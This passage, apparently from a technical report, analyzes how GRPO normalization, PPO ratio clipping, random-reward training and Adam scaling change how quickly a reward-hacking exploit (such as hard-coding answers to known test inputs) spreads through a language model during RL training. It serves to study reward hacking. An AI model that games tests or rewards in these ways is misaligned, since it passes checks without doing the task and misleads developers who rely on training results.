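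They found that dividing by the standard deviation changes this mixture. With groups of 4, the best answer settles at a share of 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. With groups of 8, the share falls from 0.792 to 0.713, while with groups of 6 it barely changes. A language model with 9 billion parameters trained on the task ended at 0.695 and 0.717 for groups of 4 and 8, within 0.01 of the predictions for normalized rewards. The division changes the mixture because it gives extra weight to groups whose rewards are close together, and in this task the makeup of a group affects both its rewards and their spread. If an exploit earned a diversity bonus, normalization could therefore change both its final share and the time it takes to get there.

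### Rare successes and lucky guesses

Mroueh regards the large advantage that group normalization assigns to a rare success as useful. When a model seldom solves a problem, its few correct solutions deserve more reinforcement, and the simulation by Bay and Yearick shows the benefit on the hardest prompts. This argument depends on the rare success being a real solution rather than an exploit.

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, object that the formula gives a lucky guess the same advantage as a correct answer reached by reasoning. In a group of 16, a lone correct response has an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing would produce four correct answers out of 16 on average. If only one response is correct, it may well be a guess, but it still gets an advantage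 of 3.87. They call the part of the advantage that comes from guessing "spurious".

The problem also arises outside multiple choice. By one count, about 56% of a widely used set of 7,500 mathematics problems have short answers that a model could sometimes guess. Always answering "2" would be right 2.7% of the time. An exploit is an extreme case because it passes every time.

Their alternative, SignBalance, gives every correct response the same advantage and scales the penalty on incorrect ones so that the advantages in a group sum to zero. When only the exploit passes, this removes the amplification at low shares. If the advantage of a correct response is set to 1, a group with k exploits pushes the log-odds by k/G, so the expected push on a rare exploit is close to p, compared with 3.87p for GRPO with groups of 16. Early growth would be nearly four times slower but still hyperbolic.

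In tests by Wang and colleagues, SignBalance did somewhat better than GRPO overall on ordinary tasks. A model with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 36.6% across eight mathematics benchmarks with SignBalance and 34.2% with GRPO. The gains were largest on AQuA (35.4% against 29.5%) and SAT-Math (71.9% against 65.6%), where answers come from a small set. On MATH-500, whose answers are harder to guess, SignBalance scored three points lower than GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average gain shrank to one point. Agents trained with SignBalance to answer questions by searching averaged 37.8%, compared with 36.0% for Search-R1, whose training setup Wang and colleagues followed.

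These results are weaker evidence against the division than they first appear. Dr. GRPO drops the division, which cuts the advantage of a lone success from 3.87 to about 1.9 times that of a success in an evenly split group, yet it scored 34.2%, the same as GRPO. DAPO keeps the division and scored 36.3%, nearly as high as SignBalance. The SAT-Math scores are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test had 64 questions and the lead was only four questions. An ablation suggests that balance is important, since giving correct and incorrect responses equal and opposite advantages without balancing the two sides averaged 35.1%.

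The objection is arithmetically correct, since a lone pass gets the same advantage however the model achieved it. At ordinary group sizes, dividing by the group's standard deviation speeds up an exploit's early growth by a constant factor of about three or four. Removing the division would delay a takeover by that factor but somewhat impair learning on hard problems, and a developer could delay the exploit equally by lowering the learning rate. The exception is a reward with a small fixed bonus, as in the household experiments, where the division turns a negligible incentive into a dominant one.

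## PPO ratio clipping as a limit on growth per batch

The growth laws so far assume that every update uses fresh responses from the current policy. Generating responses is slow, so trainers usually make several updates from one batch before sampling again. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the DAPO algorithm, describes a run that made 16 updates from each batch, with 16 responses to each of 512 prompts. By the last update, the policy differs from the one that generated the responses. PPO clips its objective to limit this difference, and GRPO and DAPO use the same kind of clipping. Clipping also limits how fast an exploit can grow within a batch, although growth can exceed this limit in several ways.

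### The clipped objective

For each token in a sampled response, the trainer computes the probability ratio ρ, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. A ratio of 1.1 means that the token has become 10% more likely since sampling. PPO maximizes the average over tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where A is the token's advantage and ε is the clip width, usually 0.2. The clip function leaves ratios between 1 − ε and 1 + ε alone and replaces any other ratio with the nearer end of that range. In GRPO, every token in a response has the same advantage.

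Inside the range the two terms are equal, and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by ρ. Outside it, the result depends on the sign of the advantage:

| | Ratio below 1 − ε | Ratio inside the range | Ratio above 1 + ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Token is updated | Token is updated | No update |
| Negative advantage | No update | Token is updated | Token is updated |

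Suppose a token has an advantage of 1 and its ratio has reached 1.3. The unclipped and clipped terms are 1.3 and 1.2, so the minimum is the constant 1.2 and its gradient is zero. With an advantage of −1, the terms are −1.3 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.3, which still depends on the ratio, so PPO can lower the probability of a token that has risen too far. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) write the same rule as a one-sided mask in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*. The mask multiplies a token's gradient by 0 if the update would push an out-of-range ratio further out, and by 1 otherwise.

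On the first update after sampling, the two policies are identical and every ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect. A trainer that makes only one update per fresh batch therefore never clips, and an exploit follows the earlier growth laws whatever the value of ε. With 16 updates per batch, clipping can affect the later updates. If the first ten make an exploit's key token 20% more likely, that token's successes contribute no gradient in the remaining six.

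The clip also limits growth when responses are stale, as happens when generation runs ahead of training. The ratio then reflects all the growth since the responses were sampled, so if they are one batch out of date, the same limit applies to two batches of growth combined.

In practice, clipping can occur even in the first update, because one program usually generates the responses and another computes the gradients (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*). The two programs give slightly different probabilities for the same parameters, and the ratio between them varies most for rare tokens. Many open-source trainers avoid this mismatch by recomputing the old probabilities in the training program. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, however, methods that calculated the ratio from these recomputed probabilities became unstable and collapsed.

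### The limit for an exploit that depends on one token

Suppose the exploit in the coding example depends on a single token. After the function's first line, the model writes either "if", and goes on to compare the input with the known test inputs, or the first token of a real algorithm. The exploit's share p is then the probability of "if". Once that probability has risen by a factor of 1 + ε, PPO stops reinforcing the token until the next batch. If nothing else moves it, the share after n batches is at most

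p(n) = p(0)(1 + ε)ⁿ.

An exploit therefore takes at least ln 50/ln(1 + ε) batches to grow from 1% to 50%, or 21.5 batches at ε = 0.2 and 15.8 at ε = 0.28.

Growth at the clipping limit is exponential, like the early part of a logistic curve, so clipping can slow a logistic takeover without changing its early shape. At ε = 0.2, each doubling takes at least 3.8 batches, and an exploit that starts at 0.1% instead of 1% needs at least 12.6 more batches.

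The later part of the curve changes. Going from 1% to 1.2% adds 0.18 to the log-odds, while going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, so the log-odds of an exploit growing at the limit rise at an increasing rate. At ε = 0.2, clipping imposes no limit above 83%, because a 20% increase would take the probability past 1. A takeover that stayed at the limit throughout would have a wait-to-rise ratio of ln 10/ln 9, or about 1.05, for any clip width. That is more abrupt than logistic growth (0.55) but much less abrupt than growth under the plain gradient (3.6).

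### How an exploit can exceed the limit

An exploit can grow faster if its probability depends on several uncertain tokens. PPO clips each token's ratio separately, so an exploit spread over T tokens can grow by a factor of (1 + ε)^T per batch. For example, an exploit made of 22 tokens with a probability of 81% each has a total probability of about 1%. With ε = 0.2, raising each token's probability by a factor of 1.2 brings the exploit to about 55% in a single batch, with all 22 ratios still in the permitted range.

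A longer exploit can grow faster under clipping only if the extra tokens are uncertain. A hard-coded answer may be hundreds of tokens long, but if nearly all of them are certain once the model has written "if", only the first token's probability has room to grow. An exploit with two uncertain tokens at 10% each needs at least 10.7 batches to grow from 1% to 50%, half the minimum for an exploit with one uncertain token.

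Some algorithms clip whole responses instead of tokens. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), as described in *UP* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), computes the ratio for a response as the geometric mean of its token ratios. If the probability of one token in a 1,000-token response rises from 1% to 50% and the others stay the same, the mean is only 1.004. GSPO would need a clip width far smaller than 0.2 to slow an exploit that depends on one token.

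An exploit can also grow past the limit when honest attempts fail. Training makes the tokens in those attempts less likely, and the softmax shifts the lost probability to the alternatives. At an exploit share of 1%, the honest token has a probability of 99%, and PPO keeps lowering it until it has fallen by a fifth, to 79.2%. If all the lost probability went to the exploit, its share would reach 20.8% in one batch.

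How well clipping limits the exploit's growth depends on p, the exploit's share of responses. With a single log-odds parameter, exploit responses supply a fraction 1 − p of the total upward push on the exploit's probability, and honest responses supply the remaining p. Once PPO stops reinforcing the exploit responses, only the push from honest responses remains. At a 1% share, that is about 1% of the total, so the limit holds fairly well, but at a 30% share it is about 30%.

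Third, clipping removes a token's gradient without holding its ratio in place. Lian (2025) explains in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* that the objective is flat beyond the limit, so no gradient pulls the policy back, and cites earlier studies that found that PPO fails to keep ratios within the range. A single large update can push the ratio past the limit before PPO clips anything. Afterwards, updates from other tokens keep changing the shared parameters, and Adam's momentum, a running average of past gradients, keeps moving the token's probability in the same direction.

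Fan and colleagues nevertheless say that the policy can't raise a token's probability above 1 + ε times its old value, and they call the room left below that limit the token's "probability capacity". The limit does hold for the push that a token gets from its own successes, but the token's actual probability can exceed it, for the reasons Lian gives.

### When clipping changes the growth curve

Researchers disagree about whether clipping matters. Rad and colleagues argue that it drops out of the growth law when steps are small. One update moves each ratio ρ away from 1 by an amount proportional to the learning rate η, so if η is small enough, no ratio reaches the fixed limits and PPO clips nothing. Multiplying the gradient by ρ then changes the average movement of the parameters only by a term proportional to η², which is negligible next to the main term.

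*DAPO* reports that tokens clipped at the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, and concludes that the limit holds back unlikely tokens in particular.

The two positions rest on different assumptions. Rad and colleagues analyze one small step and treat each response as a single option. In the *DAPO* run, the trainer made 16 updates per batch and clipped individual tokens. Each update may be small, but the clip depends on their combined effect. Most tokens that hit the upper limit are unlikely ones, partly because unlikely tokens need a smaller rise in log-odds to reach it.

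The growth laws give a rough test of which position applies to an exploit. Under the plain gradient, the share's relative growth rate is ηΔp(1 − p)². It peaks at a share of one third, where it equals 0.148ηΔ. Getting from 1% to 50% takes 108/(ηΔ) units of time. If that takes B batches, the share grows by at most about 16/B per batch in logarithmic terms. The clip at 0.2 allows ln 1.2, or 0.18, so it makes a difference only if B is below about 88. The same calculation for the other laws gives these thresholds:

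| Growth law | Share at which relative growth is fastest | Clip at 0.2 matters if 1% to 50% takes fewer than | Clip at 0.28 matters if it takes fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 33% | 88 batches | 65 batches |
| GRPO, very large groups, only the exploit passes | 25% | 35 batches | 26 batches |
| Logistic | 1% (the start) | 25 batches | 18 batches |

Rad and colleagues are therefore right that the clip can be left out of the average growth law for an exploit that takes several hundred batches to spread, but not for one that spreads within a few dozen. These thresholds rely on each batch containing enough exploit responses for the average to be meaningful. In a batch of 8,192 responses, an exploit used in 1% of them appears about 82 times, which is enough if it works on every prompt. An exploit that works on only one prompt appears rarely, and GRPO gives it a large advantage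 when it does, so it may hit the clipping limit in those few batches.

The table also shows that the clip slows the start of logistic growth, when relative growth is fastest. Under the plain gradient, the start is already slow and the clip affects the steep middle of the curve.

To see how large the effect can be, take an exploit that would grow from 1% to 50% in 20 batches under the plain gradient, with honest attempts always failing. Applying the upper limit to the exploit's token and the lower limit to the honest one, and treating the updates within each batch as continuous, gives the following times:

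| | Without clipping | With clipping at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Batches from 1% to 50% | 20 | 25 |
| Batches from 1% to 10% | 17.5 | 19 |
| Batches from 10% to 90% | 4.9 | 11 |
| Wait-to-rise ratio | 3.6 | 1.7 |

Clipping barely delays the point at which the exploit becomes visible, but it more than doubles the length of the visible rise. The rise therefore looks less abrupt on a training chart, and developers who save checkpoints regularly would have more checkpoints from the middle of it. The calculation leaves out overshooting, momentum and shared parameters, all of which would weaken the effect.

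### Experiments with looser limits

Researchers began studying clipping because of its effect on ordinary learning. In early runs for *DAPO*, the entropy of the policy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell quickly, and the responses to a prompt became nearly identical. To fix this, *DAPO* raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, a change it calls clip-higher. It keeps the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

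The model was Qwen2.5-32B, and the test was AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students. Plain GRPO scored 30. Ignoring responses cut off for length raised the score to 36, and adding clip-higher raised it to 38. Further changes, the last of them dynamic sampling, brought it to 50. Clip-higher accounted for 2 of the 20 points gained, though the entropy curve shows that it also preserved much more variety.

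Yao and colleagues tested how much clipping is needed to keep training stable. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school math problems, using responses from older versions of the policy. Without clipping, training collapsed. With clipping at 0.2, training worked about equally well whether or not the gradient was multiplied by ρ, so the stability came from the clip. They then widened the lower limit to 0.6 and the upper limit to 2.0. Training became faster and stayed stable, except in a stress test that used only responses from the initial model.

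An upper limit of 2.0 allows a token's probability to triple in each batch. An exploit that depends on one token could then go from 1% to 50% in four batches, instead of 22 under the usual limit. At least in these small experiments, the usual limit was much tighter than necessary for stable training.

Qi and colleagues tested which updates need a limit by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 math problems that it could already solve. A stable method should therefore approach 100% accuracy. Methods without a limit collapsed, even at learning rates around one millionth. The main cause was a group of updates, at most 0.5% of the total, that lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 after a failed response. Blocking only those updates kept training stable.

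Given this finding, the clip protects training by limiting updates that lower the probability of common tokens, and it slows an exploit by limiting how fast rare tokens can rise. Removing the second limit seems less risky than removing the first. Ratio clipping is poorly suited to this difference. PPO stops reinforcing a token that goes from 0.001% to 0.1%, because the ratio is 100, even though very little probability has moved, but it allows a token to fall from 99% to 80%, because the ratio is 0.81.

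In another experiment, Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and removed the limits only for tokens with a probability below 10%. The model learned considerably faster. In the baseline run, the clipped tokens mostly had probabilities below 15%, in line with the figure in *DAPO*. Direction mattered too:

- Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning.
- Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but entropy later collapsed and performance fell.
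- Removing both gave fast and stable training.

The first result is awkward for the idea behind clip-higher, because it suggests that the upper limit alone wasn't what slowed the model down.

Qi and colleagues propose replacing the ratio with an estimate of how much the whole distribution has changed. Their simplest estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BandPO*, keep the ratio but let its limits depend on the token's old probability. They choose a measure of distance between distributions, set a maximum distance δ, and work out the largest ratio that stays within it. For total variation distance, half the sum of all absolute changes in probability, the upper limit is

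1 + δ/p,

where p is the token's old probability. Multiplying by p shows that the token can gain up to δ in absolute terms, however rare it was. The version they tested uses Kullback–Leibler divergence with δ = 0.05, and its limits have to be computed numerically.

The next table shows how far one token's probability can rise in a batch under each rule before successful samples of that token stop contributing to the update. The last row uses the form of the divergence used in trust region policy optimization, PPO's predecessor.

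| Upper limit | From 0.1% | From 1% | From 10% | From 50% | Batches needed from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.2 | 0.12% | 1.2% | 12% | 60% | 22 |
| Fixed at 0.28 | 0.128% | 1.28% | 12.8% | 64% | 16 |
| Total variation, δ = 0.1 | 10.1% | 11% | 20% | 60% | 5 |
| Kullback–Leibler, δ = 0.05 | 5.4% | 7.8% | 22% | 65% | 5 |

Clip-higher changes the limit for rare tokens only slightly. The probability-aware rules nearly remove it, so an exploit that starts ten times rarer needs hardly any more batches. These figures are upper bounds on growth, and the plain gradient seldom updates a rare exploit strongly enough to reach them.

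Li and colleagues compared the rules on three sets of competition problems, averaging over 32 attempts at each problem. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the average score was 17.6% with the usual clip, 20.5% with clip-higher and 22.0% with BandPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 49.0%, 48.4% and 51.4%, so clip-higher gave no benefit with the larger model.

They also counted which tokens PPO clipped. In the 3-billion-parameter runs with fixed limits, probability increases for tokens below 20% probability made up about a fifth of all clipping. Under the usual clip, that share reached 60% during the first 50 steps, when entropy was falling fastest. BandPO reduced it to almost zero but clipped about as many tokens overall, because its limits for high-probability tokens are tighter. When they loosened those limits to match clip-higher, average scores fell.

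Fan and colleagues remove the upper limit altogether, but only setting it to infinity makes training unstable. When they tried this with Qwen3-14B-Base, the run stayed stable for about 80 steps, and then the size of the gradient grew to around 10¹³. They attribute this to the factor ρ in the gradient, which gives a larger push to a token that has become more likely and so makes it more likely still.

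Their method, UP, drops both the clip and the factor ρ for tokens with a positive advantage and keeps the usual clip for negative ones. It peaked at 51.15 on AIME 2024, compared with 47.71 for DAPO, with higher entropy and no instability. When they also removed the limits for negative advantages, training broke down within 25 steps. Qi and colleagues likewise found that the dangerous updates are the ones that penalize failures.

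UP removes the limit on how much an exploit's own successes can increase its share in each batch. Each success pushes the policy about as much as it would on the first update, so the exploit's share roughly follows the unclipped growth law from batch to batch, including the steep middle part of the curve.

### Rare exploits and rare good ideas

None of these experiments measured an exploit's share, so we can only infer how looser limits affect reward hacking. The objective depends only on a token's ratio and advantage. If the first tokens of a clever proof and a hard-coded answer are equally rare and have the same advantage, PPO treats them identically. Raising the upper limit to help rare good ideas should therefore help rare exploits too.

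A looser limit may even help exploits more than good methods. An exploit that always passes has a positive advantage every time the model tries it. A method that works 60% of the time gets positive updates for its successes and negative ones for its failures, so it is less likely to grow fast enough for the limit to matter. Good methods may also depend on a larger number of uncertain choices. A method with a 1% probability that depends on ten choices, each with a probability of 63%, can already grow sixfold per batch at ε = 0.2. An exploit that depends on one rare token can grow by only 20% per batch, so a looser limit would help it more.

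Looser limits could also work against an exploit. If they help the model find honest solutions sooner, the honest success rate rises and the reward gap shrinks before the exploit becomes common. This is most likely on problems where the honest approach starts out well ahead, as in Geodesic's three-action example. Where honest attempts almost never pass, honest success is too rare to shrink the gap in this way.

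Raising the upper clip parameter from 0.2 to 0.28 shortens the fastest possible single-token takeover by about a quarter and has almost no effect on one that takes hundreds of batches. BandPO and UP loosen the clip much more, so a developer who adopts either can't count on the clip to slow a single-token exploit once it is common enough to be sampled regularly.

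## Whether clipping favors common behaviors regardless of reward

In the growth laws above, a behavior gains share on average only if it earns more reward than the alternatives, and clipping only limits that growth. Some researchers argue that clipping also makes common behaviors more common regardless of their reward. This effect would hold an exploit back while it is rare and help it grow once it is common. Researchers can test for it by training a model on rewards that carry no information and checking whether its behavior still drifts.

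### Training on coin flips

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with groups of 16 and tested it on MATH-500, which contains 500 competition problems. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points from 49.4% in 300 steps. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points.

This effect required some rewards, but they could be very sparse. When only one response in a thousand received a reward, about one of the 64 groups in each batch contained any signal, yet accuracy eventually rose by a similar amount.

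The effect depended on the model. Of the ten models trained, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved later than the 7B model, and the Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to a behavior they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python code in its solution and predicts the output without running it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its responses. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% of the time without. Under random rewards, the share of responses with code rose gradually to as much as 95.6%. The Llama models never wrote code, so they had no such behavior to strengthen. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its responses but was less accurate with code than without.

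### How a ratio limit could favor common tokens

The proposed mechanism starts from a comparison in *DAPO*. With a clip width of 0.2, PPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% in one batch. A token that starts at 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.012, after gaining only 0.002. For a token that starts at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping doesn't prevent it from gaining the full 0.1.

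A higher ceiling doesn't raise a token's probability by itself. Shao and colleagues derive the change from how clipping treats positive and negative advantages. Under random rewards, these advantages cancel on average while the token's ratio stays within the permitted range. Above the upper limit, PPO ignores positive advantages but still applies negative ones, so the average update lowers the token's probability. Below the lower limit, the average update raises it.

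| | Token at 0.9 | Token at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.72 | 0.008 |
| Average push below the lower limit | Up | Up |
| Upper limit | 1.08 | 0.012 |
| Average push above the upper limit | Never applies | Down |

Clipping can only raise the common token's probability, but it undoes both gains and losses in the rare token's probability. Shao and colleagues conclude that probability gradually concentrates on tokens that were already likely. Their derivation assumes that a response's advantage is independent of how far its token ratios have moved. This is reasonable for their runs because they split each batch of 1,024 responses into eight updates and used each response once, so a response's coin-flip reward could hardly have influenced the updates that came before it.

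Clipping makes rare tokens slightly less likely overall, even when updates are random. A rare token's log-odds have to rise by about 0.18 to reach the upper limit but fall by 0.22 to reach the lower one. Random updates are equally likely to go either way, so they cross the upper limit more often. Raising the upper clip width to 0.28, as *DAPO* does, moves the upper limit to 0.25, so random updates cross the lower limit more often instead. When few tokens are clipped, this change should reverse the effect and make rare tokens more likely.

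Shao and colleagues tested the mechanism by removing clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the training code, enlarged each update to cover the whole batch, and shrank the batch to fit a single update. With clipping, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose along with the use of code. Without it, token probability stayed roughly constant, and neither code use nor accuracy rose reliably.

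These comparisons support the mechanism but don't isolate it well. The runs with one update per batch made an eighth as many updates, so any drift had less opportunity to build up. The runs that kept eight updates and dropped the clip varied greatly with the random seed, and some reached high accuracy by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in June 2025, but in their February 2026 revision they present clipping bias as the explanation.

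### Whether the accuracy gains are real

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used random rewards to compare four training algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and under REBEL, a method that approximates the natural gradient by regression. Under PPO and GRPO it changed considerably, but not always in the same direction. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another. The researchers attribute the changes to heuristics such as clipping and normalization, which can make an update differ from the true policy gradient.

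They also trained a policy, without a language model, to choose between two options with equal average rewards. GRPO favored whichever option was more likely at the start, while the plain policy gradient favored neither. If the two options also have the same spread of rewards, normalization affects both in the same way, so clipping is the likelier cause. This small experiment is the most direct evidence for a push toward common behaviors, because it doesn't depend on what a model learned in pretraining.

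Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that Oertell and colleagues also blame evaluation artifacts. There is good reason to suspect them here. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, whose review of such claims includes the random-reward result, argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with better prompting. Shao and colleagues found that adding meaningless Latin placeholder text to the prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy from 49.4% to 68.8%, while training on random rewards raised it to only about 71%.

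*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers contamination as another explanation. If Qwen2.5's pretraining data included benchmark problems and their solutions, random rewards could prompt the model to recall answers instead of improving its reasoning. To test this, the researchers generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Accurate rewards produced steady improvement on these problems, but random and inverted rewards did not. Results from Shao and colleagues also support this explanation. Random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME competition, but the gains from uninformative rewards such as these largely disappeared on the 2025 competition, which took place after the models were released.

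Contamination can explain why a more concentrated policy scores higher on an old benchmark, but not why the policy became more concentrated, which is the question that matters for an exploit. A behavior can spread without improving accuracy, so the share of responses with code is more informative here than the test score.

### The size of the push

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same settings and found that clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. They then derived a bound on the correction that the upper clipping limit makes to the training objective. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, groups of 16 and responses of 4,096 tokens, the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction. They conclude that clipping is too weak to provide a learning signal.

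The bound doesn't rule out a drift, because it compares average absolute sizes. Under random rewards, the unclipped part is positive as often as it is negative and largely cancels over many responses, whereas a bias in a constant direction adds up. If the correction always pointed the same way, its total would match the noise after about 17², or roughly 300, responses, which is less than one batch in these runs. The actual correction is not that consistent.

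Their training runs are stronger evidence. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, went from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps without clipping, before its gradients exploded around step 150. Random rewards can therefore raise accuracy without clipping, including in models other than Qwen.

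Chen and colleagues explain the gains by noting that random rewards misdirect less of the learning signal when most responses in a group are already correct. Their formula gives the expected loss of signal as n(G − n)/G, where n is the number of correct responses and G is the group size. Accurate rewards would have provided exactly that much signal, so on average none is left to raise accuracy. The loss is also the same for 4 correct responses out of 16 as for 12. The formula helps explain why some runs fluctuate more than others, but not why strong models improve.

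The push from clipping can be expressed as an equivalent reward gap. Suppose a behavior depends on one rare token with probability p, and rewards are coin flips. While the token's ratio is above the upper limit, the average push on the log-odds is −μp(1 − p). Here μ is half the average absolute advantage, or 0.48 for groups of 16. Below the lower limit the push is +μp(1 − p). If the ratio is above the upper limit for a fraction c₊ of updates and below the lower limit for a fraction c₋, the average drift is approximately

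−μ(c₊ − c₋)p(1 − p).

When half of all responses pass, the standard deviation of rewards is ½, and a reward gap of Δ gives a push of about 2Δp(1 − p). Clipping therefore acts on a rare behavior like a reward gap of about

−(c₊ − c₋)/4.

At the highest clipping rate that Chen and colleagues measured, 0.2%, the equivalent gap is at most 0.0005.

In the code-reasoning runs, 150 steps of random rewards raised the share of responses containing code from 65% to 82%, an increase of 0.9 in log-odds. In another run, Shao and colleagues rewarded every response that contained the word "python" and no others, a reward gap of 1. The share of code passed 99% within 20 steps, an increase of at least 4.0 in log-odds, so the behavior grew at least 33 times as fast per step as under random rewards.

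That ratio understates the difference because growth slows near 100%. If we fit the GRPO growth law for groups of 16 to the "python" run and solve for the gap that would produce the slower rise, we get about 0.01. This estimate assumes that a given push moves the model equally far in both runs.

The measured clipping rate is much too low to account for even a gap of 0.01, which would require the relevant token to be above the upper limit about 4% more often than below the lower one. Tokens that decide between code and prose may well reach the limits more often than average, since most tokens in a response are nearly certain. If they don't, chance must have contributed much of the rise. That is a serious possibility, since Oertell and colleagues found that results changed direction from seed to seed.

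### Opposite effects of the upper and lower limits

Clipping affects entropy more consistently than accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' random-reward runs, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. They show that random updates alone can change entropy. For a choice between two options, unclipped training lowers entropy on average when the likelier option has a probability below 82.4% and raises it when the probability is higher. For most tokens in a language model's responses, the likeliest option is above that threshold, which is consistent with the rise they observed without clipping.

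*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim et al., 2025) separates the effects of the two clipping limits. The upper limit blocks some positive updates. In a typical context, one token has nearly all the probability, so only the rare alternatives can rise by 20%, and blocking their gains lowers entropy. The lower limit raises entropy because it blocks some negative updates, mostly those that would make the same rare alternatives even less likely.

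This result depends on the shape of the distribution. Park and colleagues prove it for contexts in which one token is sufficiently dominant, and they checked how common such contexts are in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. When they trained a network with random initial weights, whose output is close to uniform, clipping had no directional effect and entropy stayed roughly constant.

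They also measured the effects of the two limits in an actual update. After one ordinary training step, they copied the model and the optimizer's state, then took the second step with neither limit, one of them, or both. The rewards were real, and the optimizer was AdamW, a common version of Adam.

| Limits active in the second update | Change in entropy relative to no clipping |
|---|---|
| Lower only | +0.0005 |
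| Upper only | −0.0016 |
| Both | −0.0009 |

The upper limit had nearly three times the effect of the lower one, so clipping lowered entropy overall. Park and colleagues likewise found that entropy fell in longer runs with random rewards when both limits were 0.2. Entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, including families in which random rewards don't improve accuracy. Loosening the upper limit or tightening the lower one raised entropy.

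Removing the upper clipping limit made entropy rise under random rewards. Under accurate rewards, entropy still fell, though less than with both limits in place, because the pressure toward rewarded behavior was stronger than any effect the remaining lower limit had in preserving variety.

Removing the upper limit also helped a 7-billion-parameter model keep rare solutions. Across four mathematics benchmarks, it solved 58.5% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 53.5% under the usual limits. Its average accuracy per attempt was almost the same with the upper limit removed (38.2%) as under the usual limits (38.0%).

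### Consequences for exploits

None of these studies measured an exploit. The closest case is code reasoning, a recognizable behavior whose share of responses Shao and colleagues tracked with and without clipping. But code reasoning is a legitimate way to work, and it already appeared in most responses, so their runs provide little evidence about behaviors that start in 1% of responses.

The drift under random rewards also doesn't apply directly to an exploit that always passes. The drift depends on negative updates to bring a rare token's probability back down, and such an exploit never receives any.

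Clipping also gives such an exploit no extra advantage once it is common. In the earlier example of a takeover in 20 batches, clipping lengthened the visible rise.

A bias toward common behaviors matters more for an exploit that sometimes fails, for example because a monitor catches it part of the time. If the exploit and honest work pass equally often, the reward favors neither, and clipping can determine which one spreads. With both clipping limits at 0.2, clipping would favor the more common one. A higher upper limit would weaken or reverse this bias.

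The drift quickly becomes minor once pass rates really differ. If it is equivalent to a reward gap of 0.01, as estimated from the code-reasoning runs, it would slow the early growth of a rare exploit with a real gap of 0.2 by about 5%. At the rate estimated for code reasoning, the drift alone would reduce an exploit's share from 1% to only about 0.95% over 150 steps.

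## Adam's per-parameter scaling

The growth laws above assume that each update is the gradient multiplied by a fixed learning rate. Most language-model training uses Adam or AdamW instead. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so a parameter with small gradients can move as far as one with large gradients. The plain policy gradient amplifies a rare exploit slowly because the exploit produces small gradients. Adam can remove much of that delay, but only if some parameters get their gradients mostly from the exploit.

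### The update and its scale invariance

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for every parameter:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

Here gₜ is the gradient from the current batch. The first average, m, estimates the mean gradient and supplies the momentum. The second, v, estimates the mean squared gradient. Both start at zero, so Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ to correct the bias early in training. Writing the corrected averages with hats, a parameter that maximizes reward moves by

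η·m̂ₜ/(√v̂ₜ + 10⁻⁸).

The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so m mostly reflects the last 10 batches and v the last 1,000.

Multiplying every gradient by a positive constant c multiplies m by c and v by c². Adam divides m by √v, so c cancels and the steps stay the same as long as √v is well above 10⁻⁸.

Adam therefore removes several of the effects described in earlier sections. Group normalization multiplies a rare exploit's gradient by about three or four at ordinary group sizes. If the exploit's gradient is the only one a parameter receives, Adam divides that factor out, and it would do the same to a constant factor from whitening. Adam cancels only factors shared by all of a parameter's gradients, so a factor that differs between prompts still changes each prompt's relative weight in the update.

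### One parameter for the exploit

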